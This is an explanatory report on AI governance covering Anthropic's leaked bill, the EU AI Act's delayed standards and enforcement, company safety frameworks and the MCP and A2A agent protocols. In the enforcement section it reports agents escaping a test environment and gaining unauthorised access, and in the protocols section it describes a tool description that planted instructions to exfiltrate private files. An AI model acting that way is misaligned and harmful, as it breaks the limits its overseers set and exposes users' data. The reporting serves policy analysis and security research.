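A company that asks lawmakers to wait during its years of fastest growth, then asks for rules once it has a large safety staff, may be serving its own interests. The delay spares it from regulation, and the later rules may burden its competitors more. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's requests for Congress to impose his proposals on every frontier company have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

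Amodei's self-interest doesn't make him wrong about timing, and the California academics had also made transparency central to their recommendations a year earlier. A better test is to compare what Anthropic asked for in legislative text with what it asked for in its essays. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress.

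*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaked bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case. Independent evaluators would have checked the companies' models and been required to report imminent risks within 72 hours. The companies could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

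*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July, and finds Anthropic's version much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without any licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

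Anthropic's draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE. The FRONTIER Act would have done this too, but Anthropic's version went further and would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress. This design is strange given Anthropic's view that legislation moves too slowly for AI. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

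The draft also fits poorly with Amodei's comparison to aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before passengers can fly, whereas the draft put the burden of proof on the government, which would have had to persuade a court to stop a developer from releasing its model.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people treat a circulated bill as what its sponsor is asking for, so a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations even if the sponsor would prefer something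 stronger.

Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November, as Congress prepared for Democrats to take control of both houses in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A week later he answered critics of the leaked draft in a long post, described in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026). He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. He said the company would support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and the power to block models on safety grounds. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

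Those commitments are much closer to the June essay than the leaked draft was, but Amodei made them after outsiders read the draft and objected. Legislators can agree with him that it is time for binding tests and still have someone else write them.

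## The EU AI Act and the technical standards it depends on

The EU AI Act regulates artificial intelligence in all 27 countries of the European Union. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model, and it became law in August 2024, when hundreds of millions had. It goes much further than California's SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. But legislators wrote only broad requirements for the riskiest uses of AI and left the technical detail to standards committees. The committees fell so far behind that legislators postponed those requirements in July 2026, nine days before most of them were due to apply.

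### What legislators added after 2021

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It would have banned a few uses as unacceptable, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and required some transparency for those with limited risk. This approach suits a program that does one job. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it can deprive people of their livelihoods, while similar software that recommends films is not.

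Language models didn't fit a scheme based on use, because a company that trains one can't know what its customers will do with it. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. The final Act therefore regulates systems by use and general-purpose models by capability.

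Under the new chapter, every company that supplies a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Suppliers of the most capable models must also address large-scale dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the Commission enforces these rules, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

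The 2021 proposal is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that nobody can foresee what form AI will take. But legislators noticed what it had missed while they were still considering the bill, and added it without having to start a new bill.

### How a company shows that it complies

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting broad requirements in law and leaving standards bodies to work out what those requirements mean in practice. For the AI Act, those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. Their joint committee on AI includes companies, researchers and consumer groups from more than 20 countries.

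Suppose a company sells a program for ranking job applicants. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number and no method of measuring it. A standard could specify which tests to run and how to record the results. If the company follows the standard, regulators must presume that the program meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that the program meets those requirements.

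A standard has this effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Lawyers call such a standard harmonised. Following one reduces a company's legal risk, so companies have a reason to adopt a safety standard even without the network effects that helped TCP/IP.

When a standard is late, companies must still comply from the date set in the law. They have to guess what "appropriate" means, and a regulator may later disagree. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out an answer, but a small one may have to delay its product or risk guessing wrong.

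### Two missed deadlines

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. That deadline would have given companies about fifteen months to adapt before most of the high-risk rules applied. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

The European Commission replaced its request in June 2025, partly because the original had relied on the proposal instead of the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and methods of assessing compliance. The Commission described the work as "technically complex and novel" but gave the committees ten weeks to finish, and they missed that deadline too.

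The drafting committee explained the delay to national governments that September. It said that it had few earlier standards to build on, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Its slides, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the one in the Commission's decision.

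The Commission's request was part of the problem, because it wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art, which it defined partly as what is "accepted as good practice in technology". Engineers who write standards for lifts can draw on more than a century of experience, but nobody had comparable experience of supervising a modern AI system, so the committee had to create much of the agreement it was supposed to record. OSI's delegates had been in a similar position when they tried to standardise networks that hardly anyone had used. The Commission also allowed the AI committee to copy international standards only where they were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

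National members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote. In October 2025 the two bodies introduced an "exceptional and temporary" option to skip the vote if the enquiry went well and leave any comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). This saves time, but the first version may contain mistakes that people have already pointed out.

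The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October. If legislators had kept the original deadline of 2 August, companies would have had to comply before any standard gave them legal protection.

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for governing, documenting and maintaining its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything," but good records don't make a hiring program accurate. As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development.

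In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A complainant had asked what transparency rules the standards bodies follow and how varied their experts are. These are reasonable questions, since the standards committee will largely decide what words like "appropriate" mean in practice.

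### What the EU postponed

In 2025 the Commission at first extended only the deadline for the standards, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules too. The Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission their contact point for market surveillance.

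Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable, which compares with the current one as follows:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those suppliers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
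| High-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For some products, the delay will last longer than the table suggests. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The postponement gives companies up to sixteen more months to qualify for this exemption. Many AI products change so often that they may soon lose the exemption, but it gives companies a reason not to update old designs significantly.

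The new dates are fixed, so companies will face the same problem in December 2027 if the remaining standards are late again. The Commission may need to renew its request to the standards bodies, which expires in February 2027.

Legislators also used the Omnibus to extend the Act's list of banned practices, after the widespread use of "nudification" apps persuaded them that it was incomplete. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

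### The Code of Practice

There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. The rules for these models still began on time, because the Act provides for a temporary substitute called a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describe practical steps for meeting the Act's general duties. The code was due by May 2025 under the Act but came out in July, about three weeks before the duties began.

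Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Signing gives them a way to show that they comply with the law, and those that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. In that respect the code has more force than purely voluntary AI standards, because a company that ignores it still has to obey the law.

The Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research notes that only a standard brings the presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore has less protection if a regulator thinks the code's measures were inadequate in its case. In the Omnibus, legislators acknowledged that such codes have "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to approve them through implementing acts, its formal procedure for setting detailed rules.

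Because of the code's weaker legal status, its drafters didn't need a formal vote of national standards bodies, and they finished in less than a year. The Commission has since used the same approach for the rules on AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations have signed the resulting code.

### A threshold of 10^25 operations

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators used a compute threshold as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23, to help identify general-purpose models, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose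 AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

Computation is a convenient proxy for capability because more computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Test results come later and depend on the test. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. Few companies could afford that much computation when legislators chose the threshold.

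The AI Act's training-compute threshold becomes outdated as chips get faster. If chips become ten times as fast, a thousand of them can reach the threshold in 29 days instead of 290. Smaller developers will then exceed it with models that are no more dangerous than before.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because dangerous models can fall below the threshold. Even at the lowest of Barnett's estimates, in which the computation needed falls threefold each year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take fewer than 10^23 after a little over four years. Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't count towards the threshold because it isn't training.

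The Act gives the Commission some room to correct these errors. It can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), its argument must be based on what the model can do. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. In California, only the legislature can change the equivalent definition.

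It is less clear which way the Commission should move the threshold. The Act names both hardware efficiency and algorithmic improvements as reasons for a change, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover only the leading models, in which case the threshold should rise as they grow. If it is meant to cover any model that can help someone make a pathogen, the release of more capable models is not a reason to raise the threshold, because the older ones remain just as dangerous. In the official text as of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

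### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model suppliers began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Suppliers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The office can demand information, order changes and evaluate models itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluation includes requesting access to source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

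The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that suppliers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. A week later the Commission said it had written to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for AI companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

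Two incidents that summer were an early test of the Act's reach. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the EU AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, partly because it mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market and exempts much of the testing before release, even though a model can evidently do damage during a test.

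To use these powers, the office also has to find out what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts can help, and legislators used the Omnibus to urge the Commission to provide enough permanent technical staff.

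The enforcement steps the Commission has publicised are mostly requests and warnings. They show that it can question the leading companies, but not yet that it can force any of them to change or withdraw a dangerous model.

### Premature law or early powers?

On one reading of the Act's history, the EU legislated too soon and then had to fix the law. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time.

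The high-risk rules support much of this criticism. Legislators set a date for duties whose technical content did not exist, and now admit the burden was "heavier than expected". Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. But late standards don't prove that the requirements are excessive, since the committee might have been just as slow with easier ones. The Omnibus also made some substantive cuts. For example, software that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, and AI in machinery will mostly come under a separate law.

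The rules for general-purpose models fit the opposite reading, that an early framework gave regulators powers in time. The Commission took more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforcement. If it had waited for the incidents of summer 2026 and then worked at the same pace, it could not have demanded a document from OpenAI until late 2031. A frightened legislature might have moved faster, but probably with less care. Having a law in place also made changes quicker. The Omnibus, which included the new bans, took eight months from proposal to publication.

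A mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts, very few of them from industry, anticipated some of this. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that they broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. The EU had planned its high-risk rules since 2021, but they required ten sets of standards and 27 national systems of supervision. The model rules were added late and depended on only one regulator, a fairly small number of companies and a code that was ready just in time. The ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP had similar advantages over the federal order to buy OSI products.

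The Act's record is therefore better evidence for creating powers early than for setting early deadlines for technical rules. Legislators could have avoided the last-minute postponement by starting the high-risk duties a year after the Commission cited the relevant standards. The Commission's 2025 proposal included a version of this idea, but legislators chose fixed dates, with good reason. Companies help write the standards, so without fixed dates, any company that wanted to delay the law could have done so by slowing down the committee.

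## Early technical standards for AI

European legislators passed the AI Act and then waited for committees to supply the technical detail. Some people who worry about transformative AI want experts to write good safety standards first, so that governments have something sensible to require when they decide to act.

### From informal practice to law

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung made this case on the Effective Altruism Forum when the AI Act was still a proposal. They propose finding measures that make a catastrophe from transformative AI less likely, then making sure every leading developer adopts them. Legislators rarely invent such measures. In the United States, safety rules often begin when experts from different companies share what they know and agree on good practices. A private standards body turns some of these practices into a precise standard, under a procedure that lets interested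 parties take part and appeal. A law then refers to the standard instead of spelling out the details. International bodies may later harmonise it across countries.

The case for early technical standards is mostly practical. Several companies may test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but use different questions and put in very different amounts of effort. A standard could specify how to run the test and report the result. New companies could then follow it, and a legislature could require it without having to write its own. Standards bodies can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, and a standard that rival companies have already accepted is more likely to be politically acceptable.

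O'Keefe and colleagues think standards would help even if no law mentioned them. Critics could judge companies against them, and private auditors could certify compliance. US law also gives genuine standard-setting some protection from antitrust claims, so rival laboratories can work together on safety with less legal risk.

They argue for starting early because they expect that reforming the existing standards bodies or building a new one would take several years. They don't claim to know how to make a superintelligence safe. Suppose a new body needs four years to get going and one more to write a standard, and researchers discover a reliable safety method two years before dangerous systems arrive. The standard comes out a year before those systems if the body already exists, but three years after them if people start building the body only after the discovery.

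They therefore want safety researchers to join standards committees, as Cihon (2019) urged in *Standards for AI Governance*, and to consider founding a specialised body. This body should publish its standards free of charge, revise them quickly and state how much each one reduces the worst risks. It should also forbid companies from concluding that a system is safe merely because they have completed a checklist. Another Forum post, *Supporting global coordination in AI development*, adds that international standards could ease the pressure to race by helping countries and developers trust each other.

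### How company safety frameworks became law

Frontier safety frameworks have already gone from informal practice to law. A framework is a developer's written plan for detecting dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a year. Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

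Companies made similar promises to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories.

California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers with SB 53, whose text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In it, the legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice" but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law also lets a company meet its duty to report on a new model by including the information in a "system card", a document that many developers were already publishing.

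Other states followed California. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". Illinois passed SB 315, most of which takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already serves as both the company's framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

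CSIS doubts that the EU simply exported its rules, because the laws developed together and many of the same companies, campaigners and academics advised on each. For example, Rishi Bommasani helped write the California report on frontier AI and was a vice-chair of the EU code's transparency group. These advisers closely resemble the informal network of experts that O'Keefe and colleagues describe.

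Frameworks gained legal force but lost some of their most demanding commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but doesn't specify when they must refuse to deploy a model. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. California legislators added mandatory outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed them, and New York legislators dropped a similar requirement.

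From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. But METR (2026) points out that the audit will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The EU's code is more specific. Companies that sign it must aim to protect a model's weights from insiders and from thieves other than foreign states, and they must count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider. The code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty working days with a model before its release.

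In the United States, companies developed frameworks and legislators then required them, without a formal standards body first agreeing on what an adequate framework contains. This largely skipped the middle of the path that O'Keefe and colleagues describe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could drop a commitment just by publishing a new policy.

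Legislators left room for a standards body to fill this gap. SB 53 requires each framework to describe the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Companies would not have to commit to a future safety standard in their frameworks, but any that did would be legally bound to follow it, without any amendment to the statute.

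Companies now tend to separate what the law requires from their more ambitious plans. When OpenAI (2026) announced its legal framework, it said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic (2026) still called its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect.

### Protocols for AI agents

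Companies have also adopted standards for AI agents without any law requiring them to. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, such as a calendar or a company's database. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred tools one pair at a time takes 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies give each other work.

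| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Original author | Anthropic | Google |
| Release | November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Early support | OpenAI and Google announced support within five months | More than 50 partner companies at launch |
| Governance | Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025 | Google gave it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 |

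Under MCP, an application requests a description of a tool, in ordinary language, from the tool's server and passes it to the model. If the model selects the tool, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how to contact it. One agent can then send another a task and follow its progress without access to the other agent's internal workings.

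Both protocols are informal standards that spread much as TCP/IP did, through free documents and working software. OpenAI and Google had the resources to promote a rival to MCP, but their customers would have had fewer tools to use. By December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, and its member companies pay much of the cost.

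The first version of MCP also left some security problems for later. It had no standard way for a remote server to check whether a user had permission to use it. A revision four months later added one but made it optional. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a harder problem, with a tool that appeared only to add two numbers. Its description, which the model read but the user normally did not see, contained instructions to open private files and send their contents along with the numbers, and the model followed them.

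The user had chosen to install the tool, so better passwords would not have stopped this attack. A language model receives both its user's instructions and a tool's description as text, and developers had no reliable way to make it follow only the user's. The MCP specification advises application makers to get a user's consent before running a tool, but states that the protocol itself can't enforce this.

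A2A relied from the start on existing website login methods. Its developers added digital signatures for agent cards in July 2025, again as an option. Optional signatures may spread slowly because the first companies to require them gain little, which is also why networks were slow to check Internet routes.

Public bodies have started work on technical standards for AI much sooner than they did for the Internet. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST wants industry to lead in writing the standards, while its own researchers study how to identify agents and limit what each may do. The IETF has a working group on how automated programs can prove their identity to websites. Engineers have also sent the IETF many proposals for agent protocols, but anyone may submit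 one, and a submission has no official standing.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) was fourteen months old when NIST asked its question, whereas the Internet's routing protocol went more than two decades without widely available signed records. Engineers can still change agent protocols fairly easily, but each new server that relies on them makes changing them harder.

### Why safety standards don't spread like TCP/IP

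MCP and A2A are good evidence that informal standards can still spread quickly in an industry full of rivals, but much weaker evidence that safety standards would, because a model can ignore a safety standard and still answer its users' questions. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue for governing AI through private standards, but they acknowledge that while companies benefit from adopting compatibility standards, a standard for reducing bias, for example, may only add to their costs in the short term. They also note that AI systems depend on worldwide uniformity much less than the Internet does.

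Suppose a safety test costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, $5 million of which the company would have borne. The test is worth a net $90 million to society, but the company loses $5 million by running it. Even if all its rivals adopt the test, the company still loses $5 million by joining them, and it may win customers by skipping it.

This pressure affected even Anthropic, which had championed safety frameworks. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared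 Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also reclassified some safeguards, including a demanding level of protection against theft, as recommendations for the whole industry.

The company did not weaken its existing safeguards, and it promised to publish more about its plans and risks. But the promise it withdrew was potentially the hardest to keep. Voluntary standards are least reliable in this situation, when following them would mean losing a race.

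Other developers have not done better with voluntary promises. CSIS cites a tracker that graded companies on how well they kept their Seoul commitments, with Anthropic receiving a B minus and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. A separate 2025 index found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism.

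Governments can change a company's calculation. In the example above, a fine of more than $5 million would make the test worth running if the company were sure to be caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not be enough unless the company had committed several violations. Four research groups (FHI, FLI, CLTC and CFI) argued in a joint submission to NIST that the market did not reflect the need for research and standards on AI safety and that "without greater government involvement, this need will not be met".

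Engineers could also make a safety rule a condition of connecting, just as ARPA required computers on its network to use TCP/IP. If the most popular tools rejected agents without a verified identity, developers would have to give their agents one. This could make it easier to trace a misbehaving agent and cut it off. It would not address a model that is dangerous before it connects to anything, or one whose developer keeps it for internal use.

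Standards are also limited when the main danger comes from the most advanced systems. A commenter on the Forum post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, supported the proposal but warned that standards rarely influence the leading companies and usually spread those companies' practices to everyone else. Another commenter, who works on standards, was more hopeful because the leading companies will have plenty of money and face the most public scrutiny. Anthropic had money and faced scrutiny in February 2026, but still decided that it could not act alone.

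### Can a standard come before the solution?

Nobody yet knows what a sufficient standard for aligning a superintelligence would require. Engineers can test a lift's cable with more weight than it will ever carry, but researchers have no comparable test for an AI system's aims, and models can often detect when they are being tested. One critic of the Forum post expected that a safe developer would have to go well beyond any standard. In that case, the paperwork might distract the most responsible companies and help the least responsible one to win.

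O'Keefe and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They want standards for how a company organises its work as well as for its systems, including a duty to look hard for problems that aren't on any checklist. In the comments, a defender of the proposal did not expect standards to solve alignment either, but thought they could steer research towards useful questions and limit a model's access to the Internet. Shared standards could also give countries a basis for monitoring each other under an international agreement.

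If experts can't agree on any way to verify that a type of AI system is safe, they can still write a useful standard, one that no such system can meet. Where the law requires compliance, developers would then have to keep these systems off the market until better evidence of safety existed. This puts the burden of uncertainty on developers, which is attractive if the danger is extreme.

It is hard to keep AI products off the market with a technical standard. Many of the experts on a standards committee work for the companies whose products would be excluded. And under laws such as the EU's AI Act, a company that can't meet a standard may try to show that it complies with the law in some other way.

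Mueller and Yoo worry more about standards that come too soon. An untested standard may attract no users, as happened to much of OSI, or become popular and create a false sense of safety. They accept that waiting for methods with a proven record could needlessly expose the public to danger, but think anticipatory standards usually rest on poor guesses about what will work.

The two sides disagree less about which standards to write now. Mueller and Yoo suggest procedures for testing a model's security and robustness, a common format for describing what it can and can't do, and a shared way to report its flaws to everyone affected. Companies already do some version of each, so a committee would have experience to draw on. Mueller and Yoo would wait to standardize interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, until the science is more mature. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise want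 to begin with practices that already have broad support, and to have a standards body ready for alignment methods when researchers find them.

Some of these standards could help with alignment indirectly. A shared standard for reporting that a model had deceived its developer would let researchers compare cases across companies, though it would not prevent the deception. Such a standard would also be much easier to write than one for proving that a model will never deceive anyone.

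### Who controls private standards

A standards body that could move quickly and understand frontier models would probably depend heavily on the companies that build them. Mueller and Yoo think this is acceptable because the realistic alternative, government, has its own problems. They cite reports that new graduates with doctorates in AI can earn up to $800,000 a year in industry, which few public agencies could match. They also expect competition between standards bodies to keep them responsive. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other early Web developers grew tired of the IETF's slow debates and founded a separate consortium, which standardised much of the Web.

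Mueller and Yoo describe several ways in which companies can capture a private standards body. Large firms employ people who work on standards full time, so they can answer every proposal and submit many of their own. They also know more about the technology, so other participants may not notice if a company favours a requirement that it already meets and that would be expensive for smaller rivals. A company might also hold patents on a method that the standard requires.

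Voting rules protect a minority less than the word "consensus" suggests. Suppose a committee has a hundred members, fifteen from civil society groups. Most of the fifteen object to a proposal that nearly all the other members support. Under the usual definition, the committee can still declare a consensus if it has genuinely tried to resolve the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring a consensus within each group. This would protect the fifteen, but it would also let the companies veto anything the fifteen wanted.

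The public has little control over an international standards committee and often can't read its standards without paying. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, cost 199 Swiss francs (about $250) in July 2025. Independent experts and campaigners can't join the committee directly, because each country takes part through its national standards body. If the committee writes a weak standard, voters can't remove its members the way they can remove legislators.

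Competition between standards bodies may make this worse, because companies that dislike one body's demands can take their work to a more lenient one. Mueller and Yoo think the risk of public backlash, lawsuits from injured people, and stricter government rules would restrain these companies.

Each of these restraints has weaknesses. Anthropic drew unflattering headlines when it dropped its promise to pause, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect five months later, still separates the company's recommendations for the industry from its own plans. Lawsuits usually come after the harm. Courts may also treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care, so a weak standard could protect the company that helped write it.

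The remaining restraint is the threat of regulation, which Mueller and Yoo consider one of the strongest. They want the government to watch the industry and step in if private standards prove inadequate, and they expect this to cost much less than regulating directly. But companies have little reason to fear the threat unless officials can recognise an inadequate standard, and a government that saves money by leaving the technical knowledge to industry may be unable to do that.

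## The proposal to build regulators before writing rules

Winter and Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, want democracies to hire people who understand frontier models, collect information from AI companies and give regulators adaptable legal powers before deciding what the rules should be. In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, they advise against heavy regulation in the meantime. Their plan is radical mainly because governments would devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to being ready.

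The proposal to build regulators before writing rules rests on four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what dangers it will bring or how best to govern it. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

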